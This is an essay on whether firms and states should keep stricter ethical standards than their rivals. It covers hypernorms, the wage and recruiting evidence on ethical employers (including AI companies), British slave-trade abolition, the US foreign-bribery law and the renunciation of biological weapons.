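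To help managers identify hypernorms, Donaldson and Dunfee listed eleven kinds of evidence, including the laws of many countries, the teachings of major religions, global industry standards and support from groups such as Transparency International. Scherer objects that they never explain why these eleven count, or how to weigh them when they conflict. Industry standards and international rules may also reflect the interests of whoever had the power to write them. The list also leaves a lot to judgment. Religions, philosophies and legal systems widely condemn lying, but Donaldson and Dunfee did not apply truth-telling as a hypernorm to market researchers who hide that a company hired them.

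In *Values in Tension*, a 1996 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Donaldson distinguished conflicts caused by differences in economic development from those caused by differences in culture. For the first kind, such as low wages in a poor country, he told managers to ask whether people at home would accept the practice if their own country were equally poor. The question is useful but ambiguous. Many rich countries tolerated child labour when they were poor, so it works only if managers ask what people should have accepted.

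A firm that pays more than its rivals may also lose business to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers defend very low wages, arguing that the job is the best offer the workers have. Others reply that the workers' choice is not truly voluntary, and point to firms that secured better treatment for workers abroad without serious financial harm. Those cases show only that competitive pressure is sometimes weaker than managers claim.

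In conflicts of culture, Donaldson allowed a local practice only if it is impossible to do business successfully in the country without it and it does not violate a core human value.

### A box of fruit and a watch

Suppose a publisher sells school textbooks to education ministries. In its home country, an official who takes any gift from a supplier loses his job. In another country, suppliers and officials openly exchange boxes of fruit worth about €30 at New Year, and refusing one is an insult that ends the relationship. A rival publisher there also gives the official who chooses the books a €5,000 watch a week before he decides.

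The gift of fruit raises a conflict of culture, and it passes both of Donaldson's tests because the publisher can't do business there without it and a small gift that the official returns in kind does not buy a contract. Donaldson and Dunfee would put it in the country's moral free space. The same gift would be wrong at home, where an official would see it as an attempt to gain favour. Both judgments follow from the principle that suppliers should not pay officials to favour them, so they don't require relativism.

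The rival may say that the watch is customary too. Under Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, whether this custom is a genuine local rule depends on who belongs to the community. Suppliers and officials may accept the practice, but the parents whose taxes pay for the books probably don't, and they can't easily leave. Even if the rule were genuine, it would conflict with a hypernorm against bribery, which most of the eleven kinds of evidence support. The rival's gift may make it impossible to win the contract without giving a watch, but that satisfies only one of Donaldson's tests.

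Customs can also change. Donaldson's own example was Japan, where Western executives first thought expensive business gifts were wrong and later saw them as merely different. In 1999 Japan passed a law restricting gifts to national civil servants. Stark (2015), in *Inverting Donaldson's Framework*, asks what we would learn by treating cultural conflicts as differences between stages of cultural development. The Japanese law fits this idea, though it is risky to assume that every country is moving towards one's own standards.

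Managers who ask whether they may follow foreign customs abroad should also ask what foreign managers may do in their country. *Universalizability and Reciprocity in International Business Ethics* (1999) criticises Donaldson's earlier work, arguing that treating home values as superior makes it hard to treat both sides symmetrically. The principle about gifts, however, does treat both sides alike. The home publisher should bring fruit when it goes abroad, and a foreign publisher should leave its fruit behind when it visits the home country's ministry.

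### When a rival's misconduct is relevant

A rival's misconduct is morally relevant if it changes a fact that matters to the principle in question. If a rule is meant to prevent deception, it matters whether the rival's lies have changed what the listener will believe. If a rule limits how much people must sacrifice, it matters whether the rival's cheating will ruin an honest firm or only reduce its bonus. The rival's gift of a watch affects how much the publisher loses by staying honest. But the rule against bribery also exists to get children good books at a fair price, and a second bribe would not help with that.

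A firm that wants an exception should write it as a general clause that names no one, and ask whether it would let its rival use the same clause. It could easily grant its rival the clause "We may give fruit where officials openly return gifts of the same value." It would find it harder to grant "We may give a watch if we suspect that a competitor has," because the rival can suspect the firm as easily as the firm suspects the rival. Suppose two honest publishers each have a 10 per cent chance every year of wrongly suspecting the other. If only one may act on its suspicion, the chance that it gives a needless bribe within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If both may, the chance that at least one gives a needless bribe is 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65 per cent.

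Relativists are not exempt from this test. Harman rejected the principle that whatever is wrong for me is wrong for everyone in my situation, since others may not share my morality. But he accepted that "if it is okay for me to do something", it can't be wrong for anyone else in my situation. When I say that a bribe is wrong of my rival, I appeal to standards that I assume we both accept, so they apply to me as well. On his view, a firm may hold itself to a higher standard than it demands of its rivals, but it may not condemn them for what it permits itself.

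Passing the test is not enough to justify a clause. For example, two publishers who both like giving watches would let each other do it, but the parents would still pay for the books.

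## Whether ethical firms attract better staff

Some employers argue that good conduct pays for itself through the people it attracts, although most excuses for a lower standard assume that a higher one loses money. They reason that some workers care how their employer behaves, so a firm with a good record can pay them less, choose from more applicants or keep its staff for longer. The firm uses the savings to pay for the standard. Rivals that want the same workers then adopt it too, so competition for staff raises standards.

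The argument can fail at any of these steps. Workers may care about a firm's conduct but not enough to accept lower pay, or they may accept lower pay but not save the firm enough to cover the cost of its higher standard. Rivals may also find it cheaper to raise salaries than to behave better.

### What the savings have to cover

Suppose a medical device company has 1,000 staff and an annual payroll of $200 million. It spends an extra $15 million a year to test its devices for longer than its rivals do. If its staff accept 5 per cent less pay because they approve of the testing, the company saves $10 million a year. To break even, it needs another $5 million a year from better retention, higher output or customers who will pay more. If replacing someone costs $100,000, cutting departures from 150 a year to 100 would be enough.

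The savings are much smaller where wages are low. A clothing factory with 1,000 workers on $3,000 a year would save only $150,000 from the same 5 per cent, which would pay for few safety improvements such as fire escapes.

It also matters how many workers care. If the device maker pays everyone in the same job the same wage, and 600 of its staff would accept less pay but the other 400 would leave, it can't cut wages without losing the 400. It could replace them with people who care about testing, but such people get harder to find as the company grows and hires more of them.

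Even workers who care a great deal about their employer's ethics may not have to accept lower pay. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of a workplace where men prefer coffee and women prefer tea. If both drinks cost the employer the same, the preference doesn't affect pay. Similarly, if most device makers already test carefully, an engineer who cares about testing can work for one of them at the normal wage.

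### Whether workers accept less pay

In a survey reported by Stanford GSB (2004), MBA students said they would forgo an average of 14 per cent of their expected income to work for a responsible employer, though they were not turning down any actual money.

Using actual salaries, the economist Robert Frank found in 1996 that Cornell University graduates tended to earn more in jobs that people considered less socially responsible. Benedict and McClough (2006) found a similar pattern among American business economists, who earned more in industries that students rated as less morally satisfying. In the same study, economists at profit-making firms earned almost 150 per cent more than those at non-profits, even after adjustments for qualifications and choice of sector. Conscience is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Less able people may be more likely to end up in low-paid, socially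 responsible jobs, which is hard to rule out from salary data.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, avoided this problem by advertising real jobs to people who didn't know they were in an experiment and randomly choosing which of them learned about the employer's good works. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, 434 workers gave the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. Those who had read about the employer's donations to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. The difference was only marginally significant, and it came from the highest-rated workers. Workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers asked for about seven cents more than the rest in the group that had not read about the donations, but only about one cent more in the group that had.

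In Burbano's other experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44 per cent less than the $131 that the others bid. A few very high bids account for part of this gap, which fell to roughly $30 when Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders.

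Some of these workers may have had selfish reasons for asking for less pay. On Mechanical Turk, people who took the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for less than those who didn't. A freelancer who doesn't care about charity might still accept a lower price from an employer who seems honest, because they worry about not getting paid.

The best evidence on ordinary wages comes from Sweden. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used records of the country's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, then compared workers in the top fifth of industries with similar workers in the same occupation in other industries. The main results are for men, because the military had tested their abilities when they enlisted.

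Krueger and colleagues found that men in the most sustainable industries earned about 8 per cent less. The gap was about 13 per cent in occupations that exist in nearly every industry, and about 5 per cent when they compared the same person's wages in both kinds of industry. They found no evidence that shorter hours or faster pay rises made up for the lower wages. They also cite experiments in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland in which workers accepted lower pay for responsible or meaningful work.

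Within a single industry, people at the firms with the highest environmental ratings earned about 4 per cent less than people at other firms. This smaller gap is more relevant to a firm deciding whether to behave better than its rivals, because the pay gap between railways and mines is a poor guide to what one mine would save by being cleaner than the next. If the device maker could pay 8 per cent less, it would save $16 million and cover the cost of its testing. At 4 per cent, it would save $8 million and need another $7 million.

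Work that people consider immoral tends to pay more. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) compared Swiss wages with survey ratings of how immoral each industry seemed. Wages were 7.4 to 14.8 per cent higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending on which industries and raters were included. The poorly rated industries included weapons, tobacco and lending, which may also pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

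Schneider and colleagues therefore created labour markets in a laboratory, where 240 participants competed for jobs advising a client. In some markets the job was to give honest advice, and in others it was to lie, which would probably cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. The jobs were otherwise the same. The honest job paid about 2.90 Swiss francs per round. The dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap grew over 15 rounds.

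This is good evidence that some people will give up money to avoid doing wrong themselves. It is weaker evidence that they will give up money to work for a firm with better policies, because the participants had to tell the lies personally. An accountant at a tobacco company may feel much less responsible for what it sells.

### Who applies and how well they work

A firm may gain from a good reputation even if it pays normal wages. In 2019 the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List described an experiment in which they set up a firm and recruited from more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented increased applications by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent wage rise would have. The people this advertising attracted were also more productive and did better work.

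Other evidence suggests that responsible employers get good staff. The Swedish workers in sustainable industries had higher scores on the military's tests, even though they were paid less. *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* (Nyborg, 2014) reviews laboratory experiments in which responsible firms attracted more cooperative people. People also cooperate more when their colleagues do, so attracting a few cooperative employees may make the rest more cooperative. Nyborg adds that low pay itself puts off applicants who care only about money.

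But telling staff about a firm's good works can make them behave worse. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and introduced a social responsibility programme for some of them. The programme led 24 per cent more workers to shirk their main duties. In an earlier version of the study, with more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20 per cent. List and Momeni attribute it to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. If 200 of the device maker's staff normally neglected part of their work, a 24 per cent increase would add 48.

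Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, got the opposite result in a preliminary survey, in which full-time American workers said they would be less likely to lie to a responsible employer because they would feel worse about it. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, but the temporary workers in List and Momeni's experiment may have felt little loyalty to any employer. Licensing may also be less of a problem when the standard concerns the job itself, since an engineer can hardly treat careful testing as permission to test carelessly.

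### Whether rivals copy the standard

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that rivals do copy responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people his company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, quotes a 2024 version in which Amodei said that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

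Amodei's account comes from an interested party, because Anthropic benefits if recruits and governments believe that its success improves its competitors. Critics also dispute how high Anthropic's safety standards are. The account names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check whether a rival changed because it was losing recruits or for another reason, such as a new law. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

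Amodei thinks a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up a technology whose development he now wants to slow down. A company that tries to take the lead in order to set an example therefore has to account for the harm of speeding up development.

A rival that is losing recruits can also respond by paying more. A competitor the same size as the device maker might have to pay 5 per cent more to attract the same people, which would cost it $10 million a year. Raising pay would be cheaper than matching the device maker's longer testing if the testing cost $15 million, but not if it cost only $8 million. Competition for staff is therefore more likely to spread cheap standards than expensive ones.

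If every competitor copies the testing, the first company loses its advantage, because engineers who care about testing can find it anywhere and have no reason to accept less pay. Companies may still keep the standard if it costs $8 million, because a company that dropped it would have to pay $10 million more in wages. If the standard cost $15 million, dropping it would save a company $5 million overall.

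AI companies have tried paying more. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how OpenAI responded to other companies' recruiters with generous stock awards and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Higher pay doesn't always keep staff, though. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* repeats Deedy Das's claim from June 2025 that Meta was offering more than $2 million a year and still losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic. Das had heard of about three cases and works for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

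Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. But researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence and the freedom to choose their technical approach, so someone who turns down Meta's money may do so to get more computing power rather than for ethical reasons.

### Hiring and retention at AI companies

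Independent data show that Anthropic has been unusually good at attracting and keeping staff. According to figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta (Fortune, 2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

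*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported a later analysis by the data company Zeki, which covered 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing. Suppose two companies each lose 10 per cent of their staff in a year, and one hires twice as many people as it lost while the other hires 22 times as many. Their ratios would be 2 and 22, even though their employees are equally likely to leave. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 per cent a year and DeepMind's by 27 per cent.

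Fast growth also makes loyalty at Anthropic hard to judge, because most of its staff haven't had much time to become disillusioned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of the staff had been there for less than about nine months.

These figures don't show why people chose Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, large cash offers, and the chance to get stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked new limits on publishing their work. Rivals' safety standards were not among the reasons they gave. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, but Meta, which is better known for high pay than for caution,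 took 21 per cent.

Anthropic's staff did not obviously accept less money, either. Fore reports that when the company went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. People who joined in the early years couldn't have counted on this and may have given up safer, better-paid jobs. More recent recruits had a strong financial reason to join, whatever they thought of the company's conduct. A source told Axios that Amodei worries about people joining for the money instead of the mission. A company that hires thousands of people should expect this, because few people would join out of conviction.

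Better evidence would come from people who held offers from two AI companies at once. If they regularly chose the more careful company even when it offered less, and its rivals then changed the practices these people had given as reasons for turning them down, Amodei's account would be much more convincing.

### Who stays at the worst firms

If scrupulous people move to ethical firms, less scrupulous people will fill the jobs they leave. Schneider and colleagues saw this in a laboratory job market. They first used a game to identify participants who would lie for money. These participants sought the dishonest job about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the others, and were 27 percentage points more likely to get it. There was no such difference for the honest job.

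If ethical firms attract the more conscientious staff, an industry could become more dangerous even as its best firm improves. Suppose two device makers each have ten safety engineers, five of whom would refuse to approve a faulty device, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the five at the less careful company move to the more careful one, their new employer gains little, because it already had five people who would object, while their old employer is left with nobody who would stop a faulty device.

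A scrupulous engineer might therefore do more good by staying at the worse company, but people often don't choose jobs this way. In another experiment, Schneider and colleagues offered participants a job spreading a false statement about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Someone would do the job even if a given participant refused, and whoever did it could pay a small amount to reduce the harm. A person who cared only about results had as much reason to take this job as to take one that helped the charity. Scrupulous participants still tended to avoid it, much as Williams thought George might refuse to work on chemical weapons.

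In the same experiment, workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than workers in the beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that higher wages may have made people more willing to pay. This surprising result makes the sorting less worrying, because people who accept harmful work won't necessarily do it in the most harmful way, at least when no manager is telling them to.

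The higher wages that bad firms have to pay can also discourage misconduct, but only if the misconduct earns less than the extra wages cost. A premium of 9 per cent would cost a company with a $200 million payroll $18 million a year. Misconduct worth $10 million a year would then be unprofitable, but a company that earned $30 million from it could pay the premium and keep $12 million.

### Reputation and profit

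A firm can sometimes hire staff for less just by appearing ethical. The start-up in Burbano's experiment received much lower bids from workers after stating its good intentions, which cost it nothing. Krueger and colleagues found that firms in Sweden paid higher wages in years when damaging news about their environmental, social or governance record came out. A firm that keeps the same misconduct secret may avoid paying these higher wages, so it has a reason to spend money on secrecy instead of better conduct.

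Staff are harder to fool than customers because they see how the firm works once they join. A device maker that lies to applicants about its testing may keep losing engineers who find out. Applicants can protect themselves by talking to former employees or asking for an outside audit, but a freelancer hired for a week has little reason to do either.

Even an honest firm's higher standard may stop paying for itself. If the device maker automates half of its jobs, a 5 per cent saving on the remaining payroll is worth only $5 million, while testing may still cost $15 million. Something similar could happen at AI companies. Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. If they are right, their employers will have less reason to care what they think of safety standards.

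A company that tests carefully only to attract staff would then have reason to stop. Engineers who foresee this have less reason to accept lower pay now for a standard that may not last. They will be easier to recruit if they believe the company would keep testing carefully even at a loss.

The savings can still matter to an owner who cares about patients but can afford to spend only so much to protect them. Suppose she would accept a net cost of up to $6 million a year for the longer tests. Without savings on staff, the tests cost $15 million and she gives them up. Savings of $10 million reduce the net cost to $5 million, so she keeps them. If automation then halves the savings, the net cost rises to $10 million and she gives them up.

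## What happened when states adopted a stricter standard first

A firm that adopts a stricter standard can hope its rivals will copy it to keep their staff. A state has much less of this influence over other states, so if it acts alone, it must find another way to change its rivals' behavior or accept the disadvantage when they don't change. Three cases are old enough to compare their results with opponents' predictions: Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807, the American ban on bribing foreign officials in 1977, and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

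### Britain and the slave trade

On 2 April 1792 the House of Commons debated a motion by William Wilberforce to abolish the British slave trade. Some opponents argued that France and other countries would take over whatever trade Britain gave up, so Britain would lose the business without helping any Africans.

The prime minister, William Pitt, answered them in a speech printed that year in the *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*. His main argument was that if the trade was even a thousandth part as criminal as he believed, Britain had a moral duty to give it up "even though it should be retained by other countries". He added that Britain should also do its utmost to persuade them to stop.

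Pitt then asked how the evil could ever end if every nation had "prudentially to wait till the concurrence of all the world". He said the French could use Britain's conduct as their own excuse, and with more reason, since Britain was more deeply involved than anyone else. They could also point out that Parliament had spent years collecting evidence and still allowed the trade to continue. Pitt concluded that if Britain carried on, it would have to answer for their crimes as well as its own.

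Pitt also doubted that other countries would take over Britain's share of the slave trade. France's colony of Saint-Domingue, which had taken three-quarters of the slaves that French colonies required, was in revolt. That left Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands, which would have to buy another 30,000 or 40,000 people at £40 or £50 each. Pitt estimated that they would need £1.5 million to £2 million in capital and asked where it would come from. If they took it from their other trades, British merchants could move into those.

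Wilberforce pointed to Denmark, which had just agreed to end its slave trade in ten years. He admitted that Denmark could argue more plausibly than most countries that its share of the trade was too small to matter. Britain carried almost as many enslaved people as the rest of Europe combined, so it could not make that argument.

The Commons voted by 193 to 125 to make abolition of the slave trade gradual, and the House of Lords then shelved the measure. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807. By then the risk of losing it to France was much smaller, because Britain had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar and captured most of France's overseas possessions.

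The opponents' prediction proved more accurate than Pitt's. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the most detailed account, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, reports that American, French, Spanish and other traders picked up the business Britain had left. About 771,000 enslaved people reached the Americas in the 1790s, and ships carried an average of 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850. The trade fell by about a third, although British ships had carried about half of it. This suggests that other carriers replaced roughly two-fifths of the British share, but the estimate is crude because revolution in Haiti closed one large market while rising demand for sugar enlarged others. In the late 1840s, ships were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

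### What abolition cost and how others came to follow

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

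Enforcement through naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost Britain only 0.05 per cent of national income a year. The largest losses were the slave trade itself, at 0.55 per cent, and exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54 per cent. (The items that Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95 per cent. Their total is correct only if the 0.17 per cent for lost exports to West Africa is already counted in another item.) British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805 but only 15 per cent by 1850, because rivals in Cuba and Brazil could still import slaves. So Britain's costs came mainly from its own restraint, as its opponents had warned, and much less from making others follow.

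Sweden gave up the slave trade in 1814 and the Netherlands in 1815, without much pressure. France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agreed in principle to stop between 1815 and 1826, but refused to let the Royal Navy search ships under their flags. Their refusal made the agreements nearly useless. A slave trader who feared a search under one flag could switch to another, often the American flag.

From 1835 Britain used more force against the slave trade. Its patrols off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships to about thirty by the mid-1840s. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839, and Portugal signed a treaty satisfactory to Britain in 1842. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban within months. The United States accepted mutual searches in 1862, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann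 and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

That may give Britain too much credit. *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention*, an article on the Brazilian case, argues that British action alone doesn't explain the outcome, and that law, changing norms and the Brazilian state's ability to act also mattered. Brazil had its own reasons to end the trade in 1850, including fear of slave revolts and a yellow fever epidemic that many people blamed on slave ships. But Brazil had banned the trade about twenty years earlier and done little to enforce the ban, so the timing suggests that the warships mattered a great deal.

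Britain also undermined its own policy against the slave trade in 1846, when it made sugar cheaper at home by ending the higher duties on foreign sugar. Cuban and Brazilian planters produced more sugar and bought more slaves, so British consumers were helping to fund a trade that British merchants were barred from.

### Why Britain kept paying

A cynical explanation is that Britain wanted to deprive its competitors of slaves once it had none itself. Kaufmann and Pape reply that by the late 1830s almost the only people who stood to gain from this were West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence. Most other people in Britain paid more for sugar as a result. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition served British capitalism because the sugar colonies were already in decline. Kaufmann and Pape consider this view discredited, since West Indian production and Britain's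 share of the slave trade were both still rising.

Their own explanation is partly religious and partly electoral. Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that kept Dissenters out of universities and public office. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. The gap between the two main parties from 1835 to 1857 was only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote, so both parties needed Dissenters' support.

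Research by Gwee and Tan found that members of Parliament voted against ending the naval patrols mainly because they opposed slavery on principle, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

Other countries' refusal to help may even have strengthened British resolve. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that when states share a moral project, each asks whether it is doing more than its share. Britain was acting almost alone, and people came to see the campaign as a matter of national pride. Liam Murphy's idea of fair shares would lead one to expect the opposite, although Murphy was writing about what people owe, not what motivates them.

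### The American ban on foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No other major exporter had such a law, and some, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American businesses predicted they would lose contracts to foreign competitors who could still pay bribes.

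The best-known evidence that the 1977 US ban on bribing foreign officials hurt American firms comes from *Forbidden Payment* (1995), by the economist James Hines. He compared American business in countries where bribery was common with American business elsewhere, using four measures, including foreign investment and aircraft exports. All four fell sharply in the bribe-prone countries after 1977. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important in international business.

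*The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on Competitiveness* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2017) reviews several later studies that reached different conclusions. Shang-Jin Wei found in 2000 that American investors avoided corrupt countries no more than investors from other rich countries did. Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra found in 2008 that American investors began avoiding them only after other rich countries had adopted similar laws. These results could still be consistent with Hines's, because he looked at the change soon after 1977. American firms could have lost ground at first and recovered some of it by the time Wei compared them with others. But the later results make it hard to say how much the law hurt American firms in the long run.

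Arbatskaya and Mialon also built a model of the competition. An American firm and a foreign one compete for a government contract, and each can improve its chances by offering better work or larger bribes. The American firm's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + Θ), where Θ = (*c*₁/*c*₂)^(1−α) × (*k*₁/*k*₂)^α.

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of good work for the American and the foreign firm, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their costs of bribery, including any expected fines. The official gives bribes a weight of α, from 0 to 1.

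Suppose the official gives equal weight to work and bribes, so α is one half, and the American firm can do good work at a quarter of its rival's cost. Bribery initially costs both firms the same. A ban then quadruples the cost of bribery for any firm it covers. The table shows the results, with each firm's original level of bribery set at 100.

| Whom the ban covers | American firm's chance of winning | American firm's bribery | Foreign firm's bribery |
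|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 67% | 100 | 100 |
| The American firm only | 50% | 28 | 113 |
| Both firms | 67% | 25 | 25 |

When only the American firm, the better of the two, is banned from bribing, it wins less often. Its rival bribes more because the contest is closer and a bribe is more likely to decide it. Total bribery still falls in this example, from 200 to 141, but Arbatskaya and Mialon show that it can rise if the official is very corrupt and the American firm is far better at the work. Banning both firms from bribing removes the American firm's disadvantage and nearly all the conflict between honesty and winning.

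American companies lobbied for about a decade to weaken the US ban on foreign bribery, then began pressing their government to get foreign competitors covered too. Voting for repeal was unattractive to politicians because they would have had to defend bribery in public. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and several other countries signed a convention requiring them all to ban foreign bribery. Congress then extended the American law to foreign companies that committed part of the offence in the United States.

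This gave American prosecutors a good deal of power over the rivals of American companies. Most large multinationals sell shares or bonds in the United States, which also brings them under the law. In 2016 foreign companies paid more than $2.5 billion in penalties under the law, and American companies paid less than $500 million.

The convention was much weaker without the United States behind it. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, judged in 2022 that only two of 47 leading exporters, the United States and Switzerland, were actively enforcing their bans. China and India have not joined the convention. *Foreign Bribery*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, examined all 143 American enforcement actions against publicly traded companies in its database and found that projects won through bribes were still profitable on average after the penalties, unless the company had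 also committed accounting fraud.

### The pause of 2025 and what followed

On 10 February 2025 the American government partly reversed course, citing competitiveness. In *Executive Order 14209*, Trump (2025) told the attorney general to open no new foreign bribery cases for 180 days unless an individual exception was justified. The law itself stayed in force, since only Congress can repeal it.

The pause ended early, on 9 June, with the Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). One of their aims, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, is "limiting undue burdens on American companies that operate abroad". Prosecutors are still to pursue bribery, but with a focus on certain kinds of case, including those in which bribery took business from American companies, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The law firm Dorsey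 & Whitney therefore warned foreign companies that compete with American ones to remain careful.

This response to competitive pressure differs from the one the executive order seemed to give. If prosecutors pursue foreign bribers and go easier on American ones, American companies gain an advantage rather than just losing a handicap. That weakens the claim that the law applies a common standard, though it may appeal to American exporters. Foreign governments have less reason to cooperate in cases that look like trade policy, and American prosecutors have often depended on their cooperation. When the United States prosecuted the Dutch telecoms company Vimpelcom in 2016, authorities in at least five European countries helped.

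Enforcement has continued at a lower level. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause, along with staff cuts and reversals of sanctions, weakened American enforcement and leadership. *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* (McKenzie Carrier and Carothers, 2026) agrees that the administration is undoing earlier gains but sees sources of resilience at home and abroad.

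Some cases still move forward. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials. But his employer had settled its part of the case in 2012, so his plea is weak evidence of the government's willingness to bring new cases. Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when the Justice Department brought its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). Congress passed that law in 2023 to punish foreign officials who demand bribes, which helps honest bidders without restricting them further.

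So far, other countries have not followed the United States in lowering their standards. In March 2025, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption task force. Morrison Foerster also reports that Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations in October 2026, and that Britain was considering new incentives for people to report bribery. *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (Kozlov, 2026) describes a European commitment to uphold the rules even without American involvement, though its title suggests this faces obstacles.

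Less than two years have passed, and foreign bribery cases often take much longer than that. Many of the cases that finished in 2026 began when the United States was still enforcing its law vigorously. If other governments relax enforcement, the first sign will probably be fewer new investigations.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States had a working arsenal at the time, having developed such weapons since the Second World War and tested them widely.

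The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, wanted to keep the option of offensive work. They worried that an enemy could attack with a weapon the United States could not answer in kind, or make a discovery for which the country was unprepared.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable effects. Other reasons were more self-interested. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so they are of little use on a battlefield. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that it would. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, said that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill as many people as nuclear powers could. The United States had more to lose than most countries if such weapons spread.

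Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons separate from any ban on chemical ones, and the Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibited members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but had no provision for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

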